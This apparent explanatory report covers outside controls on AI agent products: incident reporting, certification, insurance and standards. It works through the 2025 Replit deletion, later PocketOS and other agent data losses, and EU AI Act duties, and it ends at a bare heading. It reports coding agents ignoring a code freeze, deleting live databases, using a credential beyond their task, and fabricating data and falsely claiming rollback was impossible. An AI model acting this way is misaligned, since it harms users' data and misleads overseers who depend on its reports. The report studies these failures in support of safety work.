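# Incident reporting, certification, insurance and industry standards for AI agent products

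## The controls that sit above an AI agent product, and the 2025 Replit deletion

An AI agent product is software in which a language model carries out tasks for a user by calling tools, such as those for running commands, editing files or changing a database. The harness is the software around the model that gives it its tools, permissions, memory and limits. Parties outside the vendor can demand safeguards from such a product and learn from its accidents through incident reporting, certification, insurance and industry standards. Versions of all four have existed for decades in aviation and medical devices. They are new for agent products, and as of December 2026 they cover only some companies and some kinds of harm.

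The harness matters here because an agent's accidents rarely come from the model alone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of agent failures and demonstrated exploits, treats them as system failures in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tool access, untrusted content and delegated authority. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports benchmark results in which safety varied from one pairing of harness and model to another, although those results hold only for the configurations tested. An inspector or insurer who examined only the model would miss much of what causes accidents.

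### The deletion of July 2025

Replit, a company in Foster City, California, sells a platform on which people build apps by describing them to an AI agent, a practice its users call vibe coding. Its website advertised "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts and posting about it daily. The Stack reported that Replit's agent ran on two models trained by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

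The trouble began with fake data. On 17 July Lemkin wrote that the agent kept using it, along with fake reports, to cover up bugs, and he later described a database of 4,000 fictional people. He also said he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do something, but accounts differ on what. The Register's report, preserved as AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), links the warnings to the fake data, while SaaStr's account links them to the code freeze, Lemkin's instruction to change nothing without permission. Either way, the warnings were text in a chat, and SaaStr's account adds that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce a true freeze.

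The agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data, late on 17 July. In a post of 18 July, embedded in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin wrote that the deletion had happened the day before, but the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page gives the date as 18 July. SaaStr counts 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles among the losses. The same figures appear in the agent's own messages, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, and may well have come from the agent.

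The agent then wrote that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible and that no version of the database survived. This was false, and on 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack, with some scorn for Lemkin, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, conceded that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

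heise online's *Artificial intelligence* relays Lemkin's assessment that the data were real but the app was a demonstration, and that about 100 hours of work had been lost. The Stack doubted that "production" was the right word for a quickly built pet project. The case is therefore small, and for the records themselves it was close to a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, though the mechanism would have worked the same way on a hospital's appointment list.

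The platform's design explains more about the deletion than the agent's statement that it had "panicked", which much of the coverage dwelt on. The agent said this when Lemkin asked it for reasons, and a language model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of why a command ran. Replit apps used one database for both development and live customer data, according to a company blog post that PulseAugur reproduces. A Replit spokesperson said that separation had been possible before but "required manual configuration by the developer", according to a Cyber Express article that the AI Incident Database keeps as *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025). Lemkin had not known he needed to configure anything, and his company wrote, "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database."

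Masad answered on 20 July in a post that opened with the words "We saw Jason's post." He called the deletion unacceptable and announced:

- automatic separation of development and production databases, which Replit had begun to roll out over the weekend;
- staging environments, where developers can test changes before release;
- access for the agent to Replit's documentation;
- a mode for planning and chat in which the agent cannot touch the code.

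He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", as NDTV quoted him. Some of the changes soon appeared. The changelog that Replit (2025) published on 1 August lists the documentation access and a new database pane that makes the two databases easier to tell apart. A planning mode followed.

Descriptions of the main repair differ slightly. Replit's spokesperson said that the agent "cannot modify production data under any circumstance", while SaaStr understood that the new system restricted the agent to development "by default". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes developers moving changes into production by hand, with plans for the agent to help with those migrations later. An outside tester's job is to settle questions such as whether the restriction is absolute or only a default.

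### The safety control structure

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a way to describe who could have prevented an accident like this one. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when a system's behaviour breaks a safety constraint that somebody should have enforced, such as "an agent doing development work must not write to live data". The people, organisations and machines that enforce these constraints form a hierarchy called the safety control structure. Each level sends orders to the one below and receives information back from it.

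Her general diagram has two such hierarchies side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it. Each has the legislature at the top. Regulatory agencies, industry and user associations, unions, insurance companies and courts share the second level. Company management comes next, then the managers of a project or an operation, and finally the operators, automatic controllers and physical process. The second level sends regulations, standards, certification, legal penalties and case law down to the company. It receives certification documents, change reports, accident and incident reports and whistleblowers' disclosures from below. Insurers also learn from the claims their customers file, and certifiers from their audits.

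Information also has to pass sideways, between a product's maker and its customers. In Leveson's example, an aircraft manufacturer must tell airlines how its safety analysis assumed they would fly the plane, and it needs reports from them in return. Replit's design assumed that a developer would separate the databases, but the customer never learned of that assumption.

Leveson says a controller at any level needs a goal, a means of acting on the system, a model of the system that matches its real state, and feedback that keeps the model up to date. Her April 2026 paper, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, adds the ordinary management principles that a controller needs responsibility for the task, authority to act and accountability for the result. Lemkin had a clear goal on 17 July, but his means of action, model and feedback were all inadequate. His means of action was a sentence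 in a chat. He thought there were two databases when there was one, and his feedback about recovery came from the agent whose work he was trying to check.

The agent appears in two places in the diagram. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply Leveson's method to AI and note that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process. Replit's agent controlled the database, while Lemkin and the harness were supposed to control the agent.

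CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating losses. The analyst reconstructs the control structure and asks at each level why the controls did not prevent the loss and why the people involved thought their actions made sense at the time. Her 2026 paper applies it to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. The protective devices worked as designed, but the design was wrong. Plant operators followed incomplete restart instructions, and managers had never retested a catalyst whose composition had changed. Higher up, Dutch regulators were short of resources. They mainly checked that the company had the right documented procedures, made a few spot checks, and let pass conduct they might have treated as violations. A regulator's place in the control structure is therefore little evidence of effective control unless it meets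 the same conditions as any other controller.

### What the four outside controls would have done

Incident reporting means that companies and users tell an outside body about accidents and near misses, voluntarily or because they must, so that others can avoid them. If such a system had been working before the deletion, the body would have passed any earlier report of an agent damaging a shared database to Replit and its customers. After the deletion, it would have obtained the commands, the logs and the state of the backups from Replit by a deadline, and told rival vendors what it learned.

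Records of the Replit deletion show how much a report depends on its source. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, compiles its records from press coverage. The AI-generated text in its entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had his data back by 19 July. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), a study of agent logs, had to reconstruct the sequence of actions from public reporting. The reconstruction uses placeholder times and leaves the model's reasoning blank.

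Industry standards are written requirements that companies, users or professional bodies agree on. A standard for agents could have made separate databases the default and required the harness, rather than the prompt, to enforce a freeze. After the deletion, it could have made Replit's repair an expectation for every vendor. In its account, SaaStr calls for similar shared security standards, like those that cloud providers developed.

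Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, provide some evidence on what such a standard should contain. They used scripts, without a model, to run 22 typical mistakes against four common database systems. The minimum backup that each database's makers recommend reversed every loss of protected rows. Restricting permissions helped less consistently. In further trials, with small language models acting as agents on nine databases, the makers' recipes for limited access blocked most commands that drop whole tables but usually still allowed an agent to delete rows. A standard that required limited permissions but not a tested backup would therefore not ensure that deleted rows could be recovered.

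Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a written standard. A certifier with a suitable standard could have given Replit's agent a test database, declared a freeze, set a task that encouraged changes, and withheld the certificate if the agent deleted the data. After the accident, it could have repeated the test on the new design and checked whether the agent can "never" reach live data or is only kept from it by default. A certifier who only read Replit's written procedures would have repeated the weakness of the Moerdijk inspections.

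An insurer exerts control through the conditions it sets for cover and the price it charges. Before selling Replit or SaaStr a policy, it could have asked whether the agent could write to live data and who had last tested a restore. After a loss, it investigates the claim. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) examines the Replit case from the insurer's side and treats the agent's access to production data as decisive, because it meant that no technical barrier enforced the permitted limits. Sufficient evidence for a claim would include retained prompts, execution traces, database operations, the rollback state and records of human approval. The agent's own account would not be enough. Kaya and colleagues give a reason to agree, since they had no usable report from the agent after at least a fifth of the damaging trials, usually because it had reached its 15-turn limit before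 writing one.

Insurers are a weak source of incident reports because they learn of an incident only when somebody files a claim. In the Replit case, a restored database, a refund and 100 lost hours may well fall below a policyholder's deductible.

### What stood above Replit that week

Several general controls on software companies, including laws, existed in July 2025, along with a few for AI. The table lists the two groups separately. Replit and SaaStr may not have held every certificate or policy in it.

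| Outside control | General software and data rules | Rules or products for AI and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Data protection law. The EU's GDPR, where it applies, requires notice to an authority within 72 hours after a loss of personal data, unless risk to people is unlikely | The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents did not yet apply; the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois came later. Public databases collected press reports |
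| Certification | SOC 2 reports by auditors and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, both on information security | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, on how an organisation manages AI |
| Insurance | Cyber and professional liability policies, often silent on AI, neither naming nor excluding it | Affirmative cover, which names AI losses, was a small and new market |
| Industry standards | Security standards, including the separation of development from production | Voluntary frameworks for managing AI risk, written for whole organisations |

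ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard, already lists the separation of development, test and production environments among its controls. But an auditor applies that control only to the systems within the scope of a company's certificate, so a host can separate its own environments while its customers' apps use a single database for both development and production. Data protection law deals with the loss or exposure of personal data, so it would have had little relevance if the deleted database had listed spare parts. The press accounts of the deletion do not mention any certificate that Replit held, or any regulator or insurer that stepped in.

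A customer with a large audience moved the company to act. Leveson holds that safety requires only a suitable distribution of responsibility, and that much of it is best placed with company management, which has direct control over the design. She would therefore not count the absence of a regulator as a fault in itself. Standards can also take years to write, which is too slow for a product that changes monthly. Replit's managers began the central repair within days, but they had authority only over their own platform. Kaya and colleagues describe two more cases, in the first four months of 2026, in which coding agents deleted production databases on infrastructure that Replit's repair could not reach.

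## What accident records show about agent products since 2025

Coding agents kept deleting live data on other platforms after Replit's repair. The public record of these losses consists mostly of posts by the people affected, a few replies from companies, and databases that compile press reports. It shows fairly well how several accidents happened but cannot show how often they happen. None of the accounts below mentions any action by a regulator, insurer or certifier.

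### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using Cursor, Anysphere's coding agent, for a routine task in its staging environment. Cursor was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers from Railway, a hosting company.

The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a disk that holds a service's data. It looked for an API token (a string that authorises commands to a service), found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single delete command. Railway's interface did not require confirmation. In nine seconds, the command deleted the live volume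 and its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Accounts of the credential differ. Crane wrote that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, that Railway never warned that it could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens could be limited to a single project and environment, but that PocketOS's token had the widest scope. He conceded that Railway's process had not made the choice obvious and had led to "a token with more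 access than the work required". Both describe a Railway token with far too much authority. Smith's later retelling, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes an AWS key instead, which is almost certainly a mistake.

It is harder to tell whether a narrower token would have prevented the loss. Railway's project tokens limit where the holder can act, while Crane also wanted limits on which operations a token allows. A token for managing a live service's domains presumably needs access to production, and it is unclear from Abdelwahab's description whether such a token could still have deleted the volume.

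Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Crane still did not know whether recovery was possible. Cooper stepped in on Sunday evening and restored the data within an hour, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, but the delete command had made them look unavailable in the dashboard. As with Replit, the customer believed that recoverable data was gone. The Deep Dive says a three-month gap remained, while Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. Abdelwahab's account is more likely to be right, because the gap matches what Crane described on Saturday, before the recovery.

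Railway then announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already did. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how it presents token scopes. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor had made a public statement when The Deep Dive published its story.

### Other losses without an attacker

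Railway may have had an earlier warning. In about March 2026, a customer with the username johanstivenrengifo posted *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* on its help forum. The customer reported asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, after which the agent deleted the database, set up a new one, and removed the data disk, which held about 400 MB of backups of a production database. The thread shows no replies, and the customer later marked it as solved. After the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab wrote that this agent stages all destructive operations for the user to review. He did not say when that safeguard was added, so it may have come after the forum post.

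In the July 2026 case, an agent erased a live database with a command that did not look destructive. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported for the Russian site SecurityLab that a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal web project and let it run commands on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to compare two versions of the structure. Prisma does this with a "shadow" database, which it wipes first, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared because the old migration files that Prisma replayed did not include them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it was to blame. Backups and other copies restored part of the data. A filter that looked only for words such as "delete"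 or "drop" would probably have let this command through, but an account without write access to the live database would have stopped it.

In September, an agent repairing software for analysing stock-options data had to rebuild a test environment. It treated Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere, as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, it deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes and damaged the project's Git repository, leaving its file history unrecoverable. Commenters on Reddit blamed the lack of a remote backup.

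Some losses caused by agents involved no deletion. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, describes a user who told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close one cryptocurrency position. By the user's account, it moved nearly the whole balance, about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency pegged to the dollar), into another trading account. In three other cases, agents got stuck in loops and ran up a $47,000 bill each time. The study also cites a press article about an outage of about 13 hours at Amazon's cloud business, which happened after an internal coding agent chose to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment.

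| Case | How the public learned of it | Regulator, insurer or certifier | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway's built-in agent, about March 2026 | Customer's post on a help forum | No mention of any | No announced change |
| Claude Code, much of a Windows drive, by May 2026 | User's issue report on GitHub | No mention of any | No announced change |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Founder's post on X | No mention of any; the founder contacted lawyers | Railway: 48-hour undo for API deletions and delayed deletion of backups. Cursor and Anthropic: no statement in the first days |
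| Personal project on Supabase, July 2026 | Developer's post on Reddit | No mention of any | No announced change |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Press report and Reddit discussion | No mention of any | SC Media UK names neither product nor vendor |

The third column is weak evidence that nobody acted, because insurers rarely publish claims and regulators usually keep their first enquiries private. The second column is more reliable. In each case, a user or the press gave the first public notice, and the one clear repair followed the post that drew the most attention.

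### Whether the lessons of the Replit case reached other vendors

The Replit case showed the need to separate agents from live data, enforce their limits in software, and keep a recovery path that they cannot hide or destroy. Other vendors had some of these protections by 2026, but with gaps.

PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the permissions did not enforce the separation because the token also worked in production. The developer in the July case had not separated staging from production, and neither Supabase's service nor the agent's harness prevented the direct connection.

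Written instructions failed again at PocketOS. Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, and Cursor's own instructions to the model prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. He also cited a case from December 2025, when a Cursor employee acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" after an agent deleted files and stopped processes, although the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Plan Mode is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan, much like the planning mode that Replit had promised five months earlier.

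The record is best on recovery. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the company had left the API without that protection because automated deployment scripts relied on immediate execution. Abdelwahab admitted that agents were stretching the assumptions behind the API. Railway's response covers only part of what Crane asked for. He wanted a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited by operation, backups stored away from the original, published recovery times, and enforcement outside the model's instructions. The 48-hour window partly serves the purpose of a confirmation step, if somebody notices the deletion in time. Railway offered a review of tokens. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread that the customer sungkhum opened, another user was still wishing for scoped keys.

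Abdelwahab's post does not mention Replit, and Railway closed the gap only after its own customer's loss. Probably no one had the job of asking other vendors, after one company's accident, questions such as "Can an agent delete a live database through any of your interfaces, and who has tested the restore?" Ignorance is a less likely explanation, because vendors could have read about Replit's accident in the press.

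### What the collections count

Several public collections cover these accidents, but most depend on the same posts and press articles. The AI Incident Database's entry for PocketOS, *Incident 1469*, is based on three news reports, at least two of which retell Crane's post. It describes the companies' roles as "alleged". Software classified the cause as a lack of capability or robustness in the AI, a category that doesn't cover the token, the missing confirmation or the location of the backups. The database finds similar incidents by comparing text, and its list for this entry includes a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017, a 2016 cryptocurrency theft and an unbalanced video game.

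Coverage is also thin. The AI Incident Database's page on the vendor, *Cursor*, lists only two incidents, the PocketOS one and one in which a support chatbot invented a login policy. Crane names several other destructive failures in a single post.

As with Replit, the OECD monitor's summary of the PocketOS case was out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss", although it is dated the day after Railway recovered the data. An entry also need not correspond to one accident, which is a more serious problem for anyone counting them. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) treats an article about a general trend as a single incident.

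Walsh and Schulker (2025), of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, tried to identify the causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, they selected 100 incidents that involved tangible harm or a near miss and sorted them into seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards (system states that can lead to a loss). Injury and property damage were the most common losses. They found that neither the losses nor the hazards were unique to AI, although the unsafe actions behind them might be.

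Their one full CAST analysis concerns a hospital algorithm, not an agent product. The algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their future insurance costs, which understated the needs of Black patients because their past claims were lower for the same level of illness. The analysis is a useful model of method. It examines why administrators approved the algorithm and why its engineers chose cost as a measure, and it finds that neither group received feedback on how the algorithm performed in use. But its control structure stops at the hospital's administrators and the engineers, so even this study does not examine the role of regulators, insurers and certifiers.

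Cyera's collection is the largest of those that focus on damage by agents. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records dated September 2023 to May 2026 from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, research, the security press and community threads. They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. The largest named group is deletion and destruction of code, with 65 cases.

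The study's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, a total of 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. Some examples rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub, and one group includes robotaxis that stopped in traffic, which are very different from the software products discussed here. The study also repeats the claim that PocketOS permanently lost some data, which contradicts Railway's statement. Cyera has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data security software, and its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a blog series that promotes the launch of its Agent Guardian product. These problems don't make the cases false, but the total of 188 is better read as a rough count of published stories than as a measurement.

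Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible. The rise does not show that agents became more dangerous, because these collections don't measure how much agents were used. An accident rate divides accidents by use, such as flights or hours flown in aviation. If reports had risen sevenfold while agent sessions with access to live data rose tenfold, each session would have become safer. The number of accidents is also uncertain, because a loss enters the record only if somebody chooses to publish it, and Halamish and Tokarev expect heavy under-reporting.

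A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives some idea of how many incidents may be missing from public records. It found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The survey ran in September and November 2025 and drew 445 responses, according to Claw Times. That means about 209 respondents reported an incident, while Cyera counted 27 public cases for most of the same year. The two numbers measure different things, since a "security incident" can involve an attacker or do no damage. The survey was also commissioned by Zenity, which sells security software for agents. Even if the broader definition and the sponsor's interest make the survey figure much too high, most incidents probably never become public.

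### What an investigator would need

A longer list of press reports would still not explain why a particular agent deleted a particular database. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what would. They divide possible causes into three groups:

- System factors are in place before the task begins, such as training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding (roughly, the harness).
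- Contextual factors belong to the occasion: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

Each group requires different evidence. Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the instructions, the model's reasoning text, its commands and timestamps. System documents should identify the exact versions and settings and include a log of recent changes. Tool data should show what each tool could do, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before and after. Ezell and colleagues would put the less sensitive parts in the incident report and have companies keep the rest available to investigators on request. They also warn that a model's written reasoning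 does not always reflect what led to its actions.

Applied to PocketOS, the list shows how lopsided the public evidence is.

| Evidence | Published by Crane or Railway | Still needed | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The delete command; the agent's explanation afterwards; one of its rules | The original task, the reasoning before the command, the search that found the token | PocketOS, Anysphere, Anthropic |
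| System documents | The names of the product and model | Cursor's version, its approval settings, recent changes to its safeguards | Anysphere, PocketOS |
| Tool data | The API's lack of confirmation, the token's broad scope, the effect on backups | Railway's record of the token's creation and of the request | Railway |

Who should fix what depends on the missing items. The agent wrote in its explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If the same assumption appears in its reasoning before the command, the agent misunderstood the command's scope, and clearer labels on volumes might help. If the assumption appears only afterwards, the explanation may be a plausible story produced because Crane asked for one. Cursor's documentation also advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands affecting production, so an investigator would need to know whether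 PocketOS had switched them on. If it had, Anysphere has a defect to fix, and if not, the question is why the protection was optional.

Such evidence may not last. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for no storage. In its entry in Slack's app directory, Anysphere promises to destroy outdated or unused data "at the earliest reasonable opportunity" but gives no fixed period. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep data for a default period, extend that period when an investigation begins, and keep data longer for agents in riskier settings. The longer period would seem to apply to an agent that can write to a live database.

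*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) finds that existing schemes for reporting incidents miss much of what distinguishes agents from other AI systems. The paper draws on 23 experts and is mainly about attacks, but it notes that its description of the agent could also be used for accidents. That description adds records of everything the agent reads from and writes to memory, the messages that agents exchange, the chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task, and the identity and authentication token behind each tool call. A record of the identity and token would have immediately settled the confusion over PocketOS's credential.

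Their distinction between theoretical and effective autonomy is also useful for analyzing accidents. Theoretical autonomy is what the design allows an agent to do without a person, and effective autonomy is what the agent did without a person in the events that led to the incident. If a vendor advertises human approval for dangerous commands but a customer's settings let the agent skip it, a report that records only the design would miss the cause.

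More detailed records also create risks. Logs can contain customers' personal data and trade secrets, and an agent with enough access could alter them. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want storage that resists tampering. They also separate the evidence a company should keep from the smaller part it should disclose. They leave open how much of a report should be mandatory and how companies can store so much data efficiently.

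## What the legal texts require when an agent destroys data

Whether a company has to disclose such evidence depends on which law applies to it and which harms that law covers. One example can be used to compare the laws. A travel company in the EU uses a coding agent from an outside vendor, which built the agent on another developer's model. The company keeps its data with a hosting provider. While fixing a bug, the agent deletes the live customer database, which holds the names, contact details and bookings of 20,000 people. The company restores most of it after two days, but one week of bookings is permanently lost. The direct cost is €200,000. Nobody is hurt, and no outsider sees the data.

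The travel company, the agent's vendor, the model's developer and the host could each be required to file a report. Most of the duties that apply in the example fall on the travel company, which knows the least about why the agent acted as it did.

### The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 3(49), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four harms:

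- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Union's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, in the example the agent's vendor. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days for a death, and within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

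The example does not meet the Act's "high-risk" condition, which covers only listed uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, and AI in certain regulated products. A general coding agent belongs to neither group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also clarifies that a component meant only for automation, efficiency or user assistance does not perform a safety function. Agents have no general exemption, though. The same regulation gives assessment bodies a category for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", and an agent sold for screening job applicants could well be high-risk.

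Even for high-risk systems, the duty has little practical effect yet. The amending regulation, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed the sections that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The new timetable does not mention Article 73, which is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading the reporting duty began on 2 August 2026, when most of the Act was due to apply. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates, so compulsory reports under Article 73 are unlikely before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. This may exempt few agent products, because vendors change them often.

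Once the duty applies, the provider will have to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, as well as report the incident. It must also tell the authority before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files among such alterations. Replit began to roll out its repair within days of the 2025 deletion. The provider of a high-risk system could still do so, but it would have to inform the authority first.

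The draft also excludes incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users", although it covers misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A vendor could invoke this exclusion by arguing that the customer was at fault for leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it, but that error would be hard to call unexpected after several public accidents of this kind.

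### Whether a customer database counts as property

If the agent in the example were high-risk, its vendor would have to report the deletion only if it caused one of the four harms. The one most likely to apply is serious harm to property, but the Act does not specify whether property includes data.

The European Commission's draft leaves the question open. Under the draft, damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and permanence and effects on people's livelihoods also count. These tests suit a deleted database well. But the damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, a test that seems to have been written for machines and buildings. A database that a company has filled with its own bookings has no purchase price.

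The purpose of the reporting duty favours including data loss, because a lost database can reveal a dangerous design as clearly as a burnt-out machine can. The European Commission states in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) that the aims are to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build trust.

The best argument that "property" in the AI Act excludes data comes from the new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in the same year. The directive lists the destruction of property and the destruction of data as separate kinds of damage, which would have been largely unnecessary if "property" already included data. Germany's civil code also offers some support for the narrow reading, because it defines a thing as a physical object. Neither text controls the meaning of the AI Act, but together they make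 it risky to assume that a data loss counts as harm to property. California's frontier AI law avoids the problem by defining property as "tangible or intangible".

Two of the other harms could also cover lost data. One is the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right, and EU law requires companies to protect personal data against accidental loss, so a deletion could qualify. The Commission's draft would limit this category to infringements that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, which probably excludes the loss of a week of travel bookings.

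The other possibility is that the data loss irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The draft's example is the loss of patient data, civil registries or financial transactions that cannot be reliably restored. Under the draft, providers should send an initial report when they do not yet know whether the damage is irreversible. This suits agent accidents, since both Replit's and Railway's customers believed for a time that recoverable data was gone. But for AI used in running digital infrastructure, energy or water supply, the draft limits reporting under the AI Act to violations of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already require reports of disruptions.

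### The duty on developers of the largest models

Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025 and covers developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training computation exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations. The chairs who drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, assumed that these rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

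Such a developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act's only deadline is "without undue delay". The code sets limits of two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

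The code covers much of the information an investigator of the PocketOS deletion would need. A full report describes the chain of events, the inputs, the model's outputs, any safeguard that failed, and related patterns found in monitoring, which can include data on near misses. Developers who sign the code agree to keep their documentation for at least five years. They also agree to look for incidents in press reports, social media posts and incident databases, so a signatory whose model powers a popular coding agent has a reason to read posts like Jer Crane's. Signatories also agree to tell customers and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents.

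In the example, the duty would fall on the model's developer rather than the agent's vendor, because the chapter applies to models and not to AI systems. The distinction matters less if one company makes both, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. The deletion would still have to count as serious harm to property. Apart from the dispute over data, that depends on how serious the loss is, and the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems says this assessment should generally consider scale, scope and monetary value. By that measure, a loss of €200,000 at one travel company is probably too small, but the same failure at thousands of customers might be serious enough.

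The EU AI Act may not cover incidents caused by unreleased models. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a model goes on the market, although the Act's *Recital 115* refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act applied to OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 but may not apply to future incidents.

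### The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

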